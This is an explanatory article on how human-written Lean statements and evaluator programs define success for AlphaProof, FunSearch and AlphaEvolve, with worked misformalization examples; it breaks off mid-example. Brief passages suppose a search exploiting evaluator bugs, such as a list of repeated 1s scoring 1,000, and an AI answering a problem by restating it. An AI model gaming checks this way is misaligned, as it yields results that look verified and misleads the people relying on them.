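# Human-written formal statements and evaluators in automatically verified machine discovery

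## What an automatic check establishes

In automatically verified machine discovery, an AI system searches for a proof, a mathematical object or a program, and separate, ordinary software decides whether each attempt succeeds. Google DeepMind built three well-known examples: AlphaProof, which looks for formal proofs, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which evolve computer programs. Language models produce long arguments that look right but are wrong, and they produce too many for anyone to read. An automatic check lets people discard the failures without reading them and keep the successes without trusting the model.

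Before the search can start, someone has to write a specification, which defines success in a form that software can process. A specification is either a formal statement or an evaluator. A formal statement is a theorem stated in a proof language, without a proof. An evaluator is a program that runs a candidate solution and scores it. Both are written to represent the intended problem, the question people meant to ask, which often exists only as a sentence or two of English with some symbols.

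### Lean and its kernel

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (software for writing proofs that a computer can check). Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the *Introduction* to the official Lean Language Reference, the aim was to combine convenient automation with the trust that comes from a logical core small enough for other people to reimplement independently.

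Every expression in Lean has a type, which is where the tutorial chapter Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Dependent Type Theory* begins. The number 3 may have type ℕ (the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on), ℤ (the integers) or ℝ (the reals), and the type fixes what the operations on it do. Mathematical statements have a type as well, called Prop. To assert something in Lean is to write a term p of type Prop, and to prove it is to produce a term t whose type is p. Checking a proof is therefore a kind of type checking, which takes patience and no mathematical insight. Here is a small statement with its proof missing:

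```
theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  sorry
```

The name after `theorem` is only a label. The brackets declare n to be a natural number, and any hypotheses would go in the same place. The claim, that some k satisfies n + n = 2k, follows the colon. The proof belongs after `:=`, where `sorry` is a placeholder. Lean accepts the file with a warning, because `sorry` uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, that according to Lean's documentation can prove anything and should not appear in a finished proof. Replacing `sorry` with `exact ⟨n, by omega⟩` completes the theorem. This line uses n as k and leaves the remaining equation to `omega`, an automatic procedure for linear arithmetic. People who set a problem for an AI prover typically provide a statement in this form, and the prover's task is to replace `sorry` with a proof.

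Lean users call procedures like `omega` tactics. A tactic can be large, sophisticated and buggy without threatening the soundness of the whole system, because it only produces a proof term, which Lean's kernel then checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with only the minimum machinery for constructing expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. In the summary given by *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text from Peano Lab, tactics propose proofs and the kernel accepts or rejects them. An AI prover can likewise guess, or use methods that nobody understands, because the kernel checks only the finished term.

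Proofs rest on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones: a rule that logically equivalent propositions are equal, a form of the axiom of choice, and a rule about forming quotients. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so it reveals a leftover `sorry` or an added axiom, even in an earlier result the proof uses. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind hosts, counts a solution as correct if and only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms beyond the standard three.

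Formal statements also need definitions. Lean's core does not define vector bundles or prime gaps. Such definitions come mostly from Mathlib, a community project and the largest library of formal mathematics. Where Mathlib lacks one, somebody has to write it, and *Formal Conjectures* includes 251 files of such additions. The meaning of a formal statement depends on its definitions, which are not always the textbook ones. For instance, Mathlib defines limits through objects called filters, where a student would expect ε and δ. Reading one line of Lean correctly can therefore require knowing a lot of code from elsewhere.

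### Evaluators and certificates

In many problems, the goal is to find an object, and there is no single theorem to prove. Suppose the intended problem is to find a large set of whole numbers between 1 and 14 in which no three are evenly spaced, so 3, 5 and 7 cannot all appear. An evaluator for this takes a list of numbers and checks, for every pair, whether the number halfway between them is also in the list. If it finds one, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the length of the list. The candidate 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14 has 28 pairs, none with its midpoint in the set, and scores 8.

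That set is a certificate, an object whose claimed property anyone can check directly. Certificates are the best case for an evaluator because the check is finite and exact and takes only a few lines of code. A sceptic can rewrite those lines in another language or do the check by hand. The check doesn't depend on how the search found the set. A proof term is a certificate in the same sense, and the kernel checks it.

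Even a perfect certificate establishes only the specific claim that was checked. The eight numbers prove that a set of size eight exists, but ruling out a set of size nine would take a proof or an exhaustive search. Most evaluators are less conclusive than this one. For example, if an evaluator scores a sorting routine by its running time on a hundred test inputs, the score measures speed only on those inputs. It does not establish that the routine is correct and fast in general, which is the claim people want to make.

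### The inference behind "automatically verified"

When people call a mathematical result automatically verified, they are usually making an argument with the following form, where S is the formal statement and P the intended problem:

1. The checker accepts a proof of S.
2. S expresses P.
3. Therefore P is settled.

The machine performs the check in the first line, and the kernel's input contains no reference to P. Each entry in *Formal Conjectures* has an English version of the problem in a comment above the Lean code. Replacing that comment with a different conjecture would not change the kernel's result.

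*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) draws the process as a pipeline from informal problem to reported score and marks the kernel as the "trust boundary". In this account, the kernel gives mathematical certainty that the proof establishes the formal statement, but every step before and after it needs validation by other means. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, likewise notes that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement."

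The same chapter recommends a procedure for checking possibly malicious proofs, a class in which it includes unreviewed AI output. Someone in a trusted environment first writes a challenge file containing the statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. The prover returns a solution file. A tool called comparator then confirms that the statements in the two files match exactly, including every definition they use, that the kernels accept the proofs, and that the proofs use only permitted axioms. This checks the first line about as thoroughly as one could ask. The chapter then lists the remaining assumptions, including that the challenge file contains no human error.

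Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) argue in *The Faithfulness Gap* that a machine cannot check the second line too, because that would mean comparing an English sentence, which mathematicians read with the help of unspoken conventions, with an expression in a precisely defined logic. They write that there is "no executable bridge between them," whereas with ordinary code one can run tests. This is a little generous to code, since somebody has to write the tests and may get them wrong, but the main point seems right. A program can compare S with another formal statement, but that leaves open whether the other statement expresses P.

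In practice, people check whether the formal statement matches the intended one. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* inspect by hand any result on an open conjecture, because the proof may have settled a faulty statement.

The second line requires slightly more than the conclusion needs. If S is stronger than P, so that P follows from S, a proof of S still settles P. It does not settle P if S is weaker than P or about something else. The direction reverses for a disproof, so refuting an S that is stronger than P leaves P open.

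A similar argument applies to evaluators. The evaluator gives candidate c a high score, and a high score means that c solves the intended problem, so c solves it. Again, the machine supplies only the score. The second premise can fail even in the example of the evenly spaced numbers, where it seems obvious, because the evaluator as described never checks that the numbers in the list are different. If the program skips pairs of equal entries, a list of a thousand 1s scores 1,000, because it contains no three distinct, evenly spaced numbers.

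### Two minus three

Lean has similar traps, and the simplest involves subtraction. If 2 and 3 are natural numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 rather than −1. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* defines subtraction on ℕ as "truncated at 0" and gives 8 − 20 = 0 as an example. An older manual page, Lean's *Natural numbers*, includes a one-word proof that 5 − 10 = 0 and shows that the same subtraction on integers gives −5.

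Lean returns 0 by design when a larger natural number is subtracted from a smaller one. A contributor to the Lean community's forum explains in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that subtraction takes two values of a type and returns a value of the same type, so subtracting two naturals must yield a natural, and −1 is not one. The mathlib documentation *Partial predecessor and partial subtraction on the natural numbers* calls the 0 a "garbage value." Writing the numbers as integers avoids the problem, but the person writing the statement must remember to do so.

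Now suppose somebody wants to know whether the difference of two natural numbers can be negative, and writes down the claim that it cannot:

```
theorem difference_never_negative (a b : ℕ) : 0 ≤ a - b := by
  exact Nat.zero_le _
```

The kernel correctly accepts this. The proof cites the fact that every natural number is at least 0, and a − b is a natural number. In ordinary mathematics, however, the claim is false when a = 2 and b = 3. The checker has therefore accepted a proof of S even though P is false. The error is easy to spot in a theorem this short, but harder to spot when the subtraction is part of a longer formula. *FormalRx* (2026), a study of errors in machine-translated statements, notes that it is easy to overlook inside an absolute value. For example, |2 − 3| should be 1, but it becomes 0 if the subtraction is done in the natural numbers first.

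Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a real case in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems. In one problem, the set M contains the numbers a² + 1 for positive whole a, which are 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. The set N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5 for positive whole b. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains every member of M and also the number 1, so the correct answer is that M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version declares everything to be a natural number, so b² − 4b, which is computed first, becomes 0 instead of a negative number when b is less than 4.

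| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 on paper | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean, over ℕ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

In Lean, N no longer contains 1 or 2. Because 2 belongs to M, M is no longer a subset of N, and the formal statement is false even though its formula matches the one in the problem symbol for symbol. No prover can prove it, which is a nuisance for anyone measuring provers but does not lead to a false result being accepted. The error in the theorem about differences is more dangerous because the check succeeds.

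Types can change the meaning of other operations too. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of 1 / 2 * 2, which is 1 for rational numbers but 0 for natural numbers, because natural-number division discards the remainder. Simple notation can also mislead. *Maestro* (2026) reports a competition problem about f(1/2) that became false because someone typed `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2.

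### Errors in the proof, the checker and the specification

Three things can go wrong with an accepted or attempted result, and an automatic check gives very different protection against each.

If the proof contains a mistake, the kernel rejects it, whether the mistake came from a person, a tactic or a language model.

The checker itself can accept a proof it should reject. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, describes a soundness bug in Lean's kernel that the developers fixed on 28 July 2026. Several teams have independently written kernels for Lean's logic, and checking a proof with these as well helps because a false proof would have to pass all of them.

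Neither remedy helps with a mistake in the specification. The proof that a − b is never negative contains no faulty step, so every correct kernel will accept it. To find the error, somebody has to compare the statement with the question it was supposed to express.

The checker and the specification are harder to separate in an evaluator than in Lean. Lean's kernel is one program that checks every theorem, so thousands of users have had the chance to find its bugs, and the formal statement is a separate text of perhaps a few lines. In an evaluator, the same code defines success and tests for it, and people usually write that code afresh for each problem. The missing test for repeated numbers is therefore both a programming error and a wrong definition of the problem. A certificate reduces this problem, because after the search people can use different code to check the object it found.

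## What people wrote for AlphaProof, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six hard problems for school students. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the problems into formal language by hand.

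A fuller account came from Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. For the five problems in Lean, the work divided like this:

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Translate the problems into Lean | People (Lean experts) |
| Propose answers, where a problem asks for one | Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with hand-written examples |
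| Discard wrong answers | AlphaProof |
| Write variants of each problem to practise on | Mostly Gemini, prompted from a curated set of 791 example pairs |
| Search for a proof | AlphaProof |
| Check the proof | Lean |
| Award points | People (Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers) |

Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Myers, chair of the committee that selected the problems, gave full marks to all three AlphaProof solutions. Each solution had taken two to three days of computation. Before the contest, people had also added about 100 elementary theorems, a few definitions and some tactics to AlphaProof's copy of Lean's library.

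Google DeepMind had a model that could translate problems into Lean, but after consulting the judges, it had experts translate them instead. The judges mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the formal problems. Hubert and colleagues compare this to giving contestants the paper in their native language, but the work was less routine than that suggests. The experts tried and failed for the whole first day to formalize Problem 5, about a snail crossing a grid with hidden monsters. AlphaProof never solved that problem or the other combinatorics problem.

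### One problem in English and in Lean

Problem 1 is the easiest to read in both languages. On the Lean community's forum, Eric Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, confirmed that AlphaProof received something like this:

```
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, n > 0 →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊k * α⌋} = _ := by
  sorry
```

Here is the English wording, as given by Myers, in *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 1*, next to the Lean that expresses it:

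| English | Lean |
|---|---|
| Determine all real numbers α such that, | `α : ℝ`, and the blank `_` after the equals sign |
| for every positive integer n, | `∀ n : ℕ, n > 0 →` |
| ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + ... + ⌊nα⌋ | `∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊k * α⌋` |
| is a multiple of n. | `(n : ℤ) ∣` |

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round a number down to an integer, and `Finset.Icc 1 n` is the whole numbers from 1 to n. The left side of the equation is the set of all α with the required property. The solver has to replace `_` with a description of that set, and then `sorry` with a proof that the two sets are equal. The answer is the even integers. If α = 2, for example, the sum is 2 + 4 + ... + 2n = n(n + 1), which is a multiple of n.

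Even here the translator had decisions to make. The sum can be negative because α can be, so the translator converted n from a natural number to an integer in the condition that n divides the sum. The translator also used an equals sign, which requires a proof that every even integer works and that no other number does.

Problem 6 needed more care. It defines a class of "aquaesulian" functions on the rational numbers and asks for the smallest integer c such that, for each function f in the class, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values (wording from *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, 2024). Google DeepMind's published Lean version counts those values with Mathlib's `Set.ncard`, which returns 0 for an infinite set. Used alone, it would have counted infinitely many values as none. The experts avoided this by adding a separate condition that the set of values is finite. Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization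 conventions*, recommends other ways of counting in such problems because of this default value.

### Who finds the answer

Four of the five problems asked contestants to find an answer and prove it correct. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. A wrong candidate for Problem 1 is often easy to refute. For example, if Gemini proposes "all integers", taking α = 1 and n = 2 gives 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

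AlphaProof refuted 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. Problem 6 asks for the smallest possible c, and the rate is probably low because no single calculation refutes a value that is too large. Showing that 3 is not the smallest requires proving that 2 is enough, which is the hard part of the problem. Hubert and colleagues' claim that AlphaProof rapidly refuted "the vast majority" of incorrect candidates is therefore much more accurate for Problems 1 and 2 than for Problem 6.

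People did not give AlphaProof the answer to Problem 6, though some readers concluded that they had because the published theorem contains the correct answer, 2. The theorem would look the same whoever or whatever supplied the answer, and the kernel does not record where it came from, so readers have to rely on the developers' description of the procedure.

Lean users call a problem "easy mode" if its formal statement contains the answer and "hard mode" if the solver has to find it. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) rewrote two standard sets of competition problems in hard mode. In miniF2F, one of the two sets, 194 of the 244 test problems required an answer that the usual Lean version states. The easy-mode version of their example from the 1962 IMO is also too weak, because it requires only a proof that every solution lies in certain ranges, not that every number in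 those ranges is a solution.

Giving away the answer can be a large hint for a human contestant. It may help AI systems less than the name "easy mode" suggests, since Liu and colleagues also found that leading language models gave the right answer to over 80% of a set of problems, while formal provers solved under 10% of the same set. The 2024 contest fits this pattern, as Gemini's guesses included the correct answer to all four problems, including Problem 5, which AlphaProof could not prove.

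With its largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved 58.3% of a set of 258 past IMO problems and 56.1% of a set of university-level problems from the Putnam competition. These scores seem to measure proving alone, not finding answers. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, the public release of the IMO set, includes the answers in the statements. In the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the theorem for a Putnam problem about the possible values of an infinite sum of squares also contains the answer (every number strictly between 0 and A²). Hubert and colleagues describe guessing answers only for the 2024 contest.

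Hard mode also requires checking that an answer doesn't just restate the question, which the kernel cannot do. In the forum thread *The set of all even numbers*, which AaronHu started in 2024, Mario Carneiro asked what would stop an AI from answering Problem 1 with the very set in the question. Myers gives the example of a problem that asks for all exponents n such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Proving the proper answer, 1 and 2, amounts to proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a solver could define its answer as the set of exponents described in the question, and Lean would accept a one-step proof of the equality because both sides are identical.

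Wieser replied to Carneiro by asking what prevents a human contestant from doing the same. Presumably the graders do. Myers accordingly requires a person to inspect each answer, and another forum contributor, Jason Rute, suggested that a language model could do it. Both approaches require a judgement about what counts as an answer, in addition to the proof check.

### Eighty million statements for training

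AlphaProof learned by practising on formal problems, and it needed far more of them than people had written. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and for about 50 of these they also wrote out their reasoning. Hubert and colleagues used this material to train a version of Gemini to translate problems into Lean. They then had it translate problems that experts had already translated, and used AlphaProof to try to prove that the two versions were equivalent. Translations proved equivalent became new training examples for the translator.

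The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Producing them took roughly 100,000 days of processor time, compared with roughly 80,000 for the main training run that used them.

Many of the statements must have been misformalizations. Lean experts tested the translator on 50 representative IMO problems and judged 60% of its translations correct, with a low of 33.3% in combinatorics. The error rate in the training set may have been different, since much of it was presumably easier than the IMO and the test used extra filtering. A benchmark with a similar error rate would be close to useless, but AlphaProof became the strongest formal prover of its time after training on these statements.

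This worked because nobody needed to know what the statements meant. AlphaProof chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement, and learned from whatever Lean accepted. If the translator garbles a problem and the result is false, AlphaProof disproves it, learns from the disproof and is not given the statement again. If the garbled version is true, it is a different exercise. If it is trivial, AlphaProof soon proves it every time and the training system almost stops assigning it. In each case the proof or disproof is sound training data, because it concerns only the formal statement S and not the intended problem P.

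Errors in the exercises mostly waste training effort. AlphaProof uses up computation on a statement it can neither prove nor disprove, and a large number of statements that are false for silly reasons could crowd out useful practice. But the errors are spread over 80 million exercises, and people can tell whether training is working from AlphaProof's performance on carefully written problems.

At the contest, people wanted to use each of the five formal statements to draw a conclusion about the original problem, P. A bad translation could have produced a valid proof of the wrong theorem, or a problem with no solution. Google DeepMind ran its translator on the contest problems as a side experiment, and it translated Problems 1, 2 and 6 correctly. AlphaProof solved those same three, so the machine translations might have led to the same score. But someone would still have had to read all five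 translations to know which to trust.

Because the prover can refute false statements, it has since become useful for auditing formal statements that people wrote. At the 2025 IMO, Google DeepMind replaced the formal approach with an advanced Gemini model that worked from the official English problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the 4.5-hour time limit for each session. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the model scored 35 points, enough for gold. Working in English removed the risk of a bad translation, but the kernel could no longer check the proofs, so human graders had to read every one. Google DeepMind continued the formal approach with a later system, AlphaProof Nexus.

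### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch is older than AlphaProof and uses no formal statements. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a search for programs that construct good solutions. FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets.

The cap set problem concerns lists of n digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for a given n. The card game Set is the case n = 4, where each card represents a list of four digits and the largest cap set has 20 cards. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, far too many to check every collection.

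The program for this problem had roughly the following structure, simplified here:

```
def evaluate(n):               # written by people
    points = solve(n)
    return len(points) if is_cap_set(points) else None

def solve(n):                  # written by people
    chosen = []
    for v in sort_by_priority(all_lists(n)):
        if can_add(v, chosen):     # would v complete a line?
            chosen.append(v)
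    return chosen

def priority(v, n):            # rewritten by the language model
    return 0.0
```

People wrote everything except the body of `priority`, which decides the order in which `solve` considers the lists. The initial version gives every list the same priority. A language model proposes a new version, the computer runs the whole program, and `evaluate` returns the size of the resulting cap set. FunSearch keeps the better versions in a pool and shows some of them to the model as examples for its next attempt. It repeats this cycle on the order of a million times.

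In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists; the previous record was 496. The set is a certificate of the kind described earlier. Any two lists determine the third one on their line, so verifying the set means checking only 130,816 pairs, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

The division of labour also made this specification unusually safe. Whatever numbers `priority` returns, `solve` never adds a list that would complete a line, so even a bad proposal produces a valid cap set, though a small one. The model could not get a high score without a large cap set unless it interfered with the rest of the program.

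People also contributed between runs. In related work on how fast the largest cap sets grow with n, the researchers read an evolved program, noticed that it treated the digits symmetrically, and built that symmetry into the next search. This helped raise the known lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

The same method gives a weaker kind of result for online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. People wrote a simulator, chose the test items and supplied a standard rule called best fit, which puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. The language model rewrote the rule, and the evaluator counted the bins used.

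On one family of randomly generated tests with 100,000 items each, the evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while best fit used 3.79% more. The rule had evolved on much smaller tests, so it had not memorized these. But the result is an average over items generated by a method people chose, and a real warehouse may receive a different mix of sizes.

### AlphaEvolve, from exact certificates to data centres

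AlphaEvolve succeeded FunSearch in 2025 and can rewrite entire programs in several languages, whereas FunSearch evolved one short Python function. The user has to supply a starting program, with the parts to evolve marked, and an evaluator that returns one or more numbers to maximize (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Users can add background, such as equations or papers, but the evaluator alone determines what counts as progress, even when it contains a mistake that the search can exploit.

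AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. In both methods, each multiplication is between a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix and a weighted sum of entries from the second, and weighted sums of the products give the entries of the answer. The full list of weights is a certificate, which can be checked by expanding the algebra and comparing 4,096 coefficients with those in the definition of matrix multiplication. Every coefficient must match exactly. AlphaEvolve was evolving a numerical search program, which produces decimals. To prevent approximate matches from passing, the evaluator rounded the weights to whole or half numbers before checking them.

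AlphaEvolve's method multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications and does not assume that ab = ba for the entries. Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that also uses 48 multiplications, but it needs that assumption. The difference matters because people multiply large matrices by cutting them into blocks and treating each block as an entry, and for blocks ab and ba generally differ. The 4,096 equations require the method to work without assuming ab = ba, a condition that newspaper headlines usually leave out.

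AlphaEvolve also improved a bound on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In dimension 11, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The certificate is a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates, in which the distance between any two points is at least the distance from any point to the origin. In a triangle formed by the origin and two of these points, the side opposite the origin is therefore the longest or tied for longest, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees, the smallest angle at which two spheres touching the central one don't overlap. Verifying the certificate means checking 175,528 pairs of points, which requires no rounding.

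In Google's data centres, a scheduler assigns each job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has spare processors, those processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a short function that ranks the machines for each job. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google later reported that the function recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

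A high simulator score is evidence about the real data centres only if the simulator models them well and future jobs resemble past ones, so no list of numbers could certify the 0.7% result. Google tested the function on more recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it and measured the effect on live machines. Those measurements agreed with the simulator and are much stronger evidence for the 0.7% than the score that guided the search.

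## How a formal statement can differ from the intended problem

Google could compare its simulator's scores with measurements from real machines, but there is no comparable measurement for a formal statement. People can only read it and compare it with what they meant, which they may never have written down in full. *Formal Conjectures* calls a formal statement a misformalization if it does not faithfully capture the intended mathematical statement. By this definition, a translator who turns every word of a problem into correct Lean has still produced a misformalization if the wording misstated the intended problem.

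A problem therefore exists in three versions: the one people had in mind, the one they wrote in English and the one in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* sorts errors by where the meaning changed. At the translation level, the English is accurate and explicit, and the Lean departs from it. At the underspecified level, the English is accurate but leaves out a detail. At the source level, the English itself is not what its author intended. The maintainers divide these levels into six types and have counted 291 cases that contributors corrected:

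| Level | Type | What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses an expression differently from the way the translator read it | 9 |
| Translation | Semantic | A type or operation in Lean behaves differently from what the translator expected | 103 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The translator used a wrong quantifier or connective, or left out a stated hypothesis | 140 |
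| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source relies on a condition that experts take for granted | 23 |
| Source | Reporting | The wording changed as people copied the problem, usually through a typo | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical error | 1 |

Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 cases (87%), so somebody who knew Lean and had the English text could have seen most of the mistakes. But the table covers only errors that people found. Errors involving unstated conventions probably make up a larger share of the errors nobody has found, because noticing them takes somebody who knows the subject.

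The sorting also takes judgement. Many of the problems come from a website that numbers questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For problem 128, the website has "subgraph" where a paper by Erdős has "induced subgraph", a narrower term. The maintainers counted this as an implicit convention but noted that it might also be a reporting error. The same Lean statement also contained translation errors.

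### Syntax and library definitions

Erdős problem 1054 concerns the divisors of whole numbers. Take a number m, list its divisors in increasing order and add them up from the start, stopping anywhere. The smallest m for which one of these running totals equals n is called f(n). For example, f(7) = 4, because 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and no smaller m works. One part of the problem is whether the limsup of f(n)/n is infinite, which here means whether the ratio eventually exceeds every bound. The Lean version changed by one bracket:

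```
-- before
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤) ↔ answer(sorry)
-- after
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤ ↔ answer(sorry)
```

The symbol `⊤` is infinity, and `answer(sorry)` is a placeholder for True or False. In the corrected line, Lean takes the limsup of the ratios and compares it with infinity. In the earlier line, the bracket closes too late, so Lean compares each ratio with infinity separately, and the function returns a truth value instead of a number. Lean accepts the limsup of these truth values because Mathlib ranks False below True. The result is the claim that f(n)/n equals infinity for infinitely many n. A ratio of two whole numbers never equals infinity, so the answer to this accidental question is no, and the proof is short.

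Semantic errors are much more common, and they are harder to see because the formula often looks right. One contributor needed to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```
-- before
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
-- after
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

On paper, 1 + 3x + 5x² has three coefficients. In Mathlib, every polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number i, and the coefficients above the degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfies the earlier definition. Any statement of the form "every polynomial with odd coefficients has property X" would then be true, and any statement that such a polynomial exists would be false.

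A definition in group theory also went wrong because of the number 0. If a finite set S generates a group, some of the group's elements are products of at most n factors, each an element of S or the inverse of one. The group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, the number of such elements never exceeds C·nᵈ.

```
-- before
∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
-- after
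∀ n > 0, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
```

The integers under addition should count as a group of polynomial growth. With steps of 1 and −1, one can reach 2n + 1 integers in at most n steps, which is no more than 3n when n is at least 1. But at n = 0 the count is 1, because the starting point is included, while 3·0 is 0. Any bound C·nᵈ with d positive fails at n = 0 for the same reason. If d is 0, Lean evaluates 0⁰ as 1 and the inequality can hold at n = 0, but then the bound is the constant C for every n, so the group must be finite. The earlier definition therefore covers only finite groups. Gromov's deep theorem that every finitely generated group of polynomial growth has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index would be trivial under this definition, because in a finite group the subgroup containing only the identity is nilpotent and has finite index.

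Other semantic errors come from library definitions with familiar names. Erdős problem 274 is about splitting a group into cosets (shifted copies of subgroups), and an early Lean version used Mathlib's `Partition`. When `Partition` is applied to subgroups, its parts only have to generate the whole group together, not to cover it. For example, the even integers and the multiples of 3 together generate every integer, since 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 1, 5 or 7. The corrected version defines a covering from scratch and requires the union of the cosets to be the whole group.

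Besides truncating subtraction, Lean gives 0 for division by zero, and Mathlib gives 0 for the square root of a negative number. Myers calls these results junk values and recommends that a formal statement never require anyone to prove something about them. But he also points out that some expressions are correct in spite of them, such as n(n − 1)/2. At n = 0, Lean evaluates n − 1 as 0 instead of −1, but the product is 0 either way. Reviewers therefore can't simply ban these operations and have to work out whether a junk value changes the result.

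### Quantifiers and missing hypotheses

Misrepresentation, the largest group in the table, has less to do with Lean's peculiarities. Erdős problem 944 is the question of whether, for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph with certain colouring properties. One is that the graph needs exactly k colours to ensure that no two neighbouring vertices share one.

```
-- before
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
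-- after
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
```

Here `SimpleGraph V` is the type of graphs whose vertices are the elements of V. The earlier line doesn't introduce V, because the file had declared it further up as a variable shared by several theorems. V was therefore fixed before k and r, so the same set of vertices had to work for every k. No finite set can do that, since a graph with fewer than k vertices never needs k colours. In the corrected line, V is chosen after k and r and can depend on them. A reader who looked only at the theorem would have had trouble spotting the difference.

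Mohammad and Sheikh illustrate similar mistakes with the extreme value theorem, which in their English version is "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded. Their faithful translation is:

```
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
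```

The conclusion is that K contains a point x at which f is at least as large as at every other point of K. Their second version, `evt_B`, leaves out `hne`, the hypothesis that K is not empty. The empty set counts as compact and contains no x at all, so `evt_B` is false. Their third version, `evt_C`, keeps every hypothesis and reverses the quantifiers in the conclusion:

```
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
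```

Now x can depend on y, so taking x = y proves the theorem without using compactness or continuity. Lean accepts all three versions as well-formed statements. Mohammad and Sheikh argue that errors like `evt_C` are the most likely in practice because the resulting statements remain provable. It seems more accurate to say that provability helps such errors persist, since a translator is no more likely to make a mistake when the result is easy to prove.

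The English version of the theorem doesn't mention that K must be non-empty either. A translator who wrote `evt_B` would have followed the text exactly, so *Formal Conjectures* would call this an implicit convention. Problem 58 on Ben Green's list of open problems led to a similar error. Suppose A and B are sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. Must some sum a + b, with a from A and b from B, be composite?

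```
-- before
∀ᵉ (N ≥ (1 : ℕ)) (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N), ...
-- after
∀ᶠ (N : ℕ) in Filter.atTop,
  ∀ᵉ (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N), ...
```

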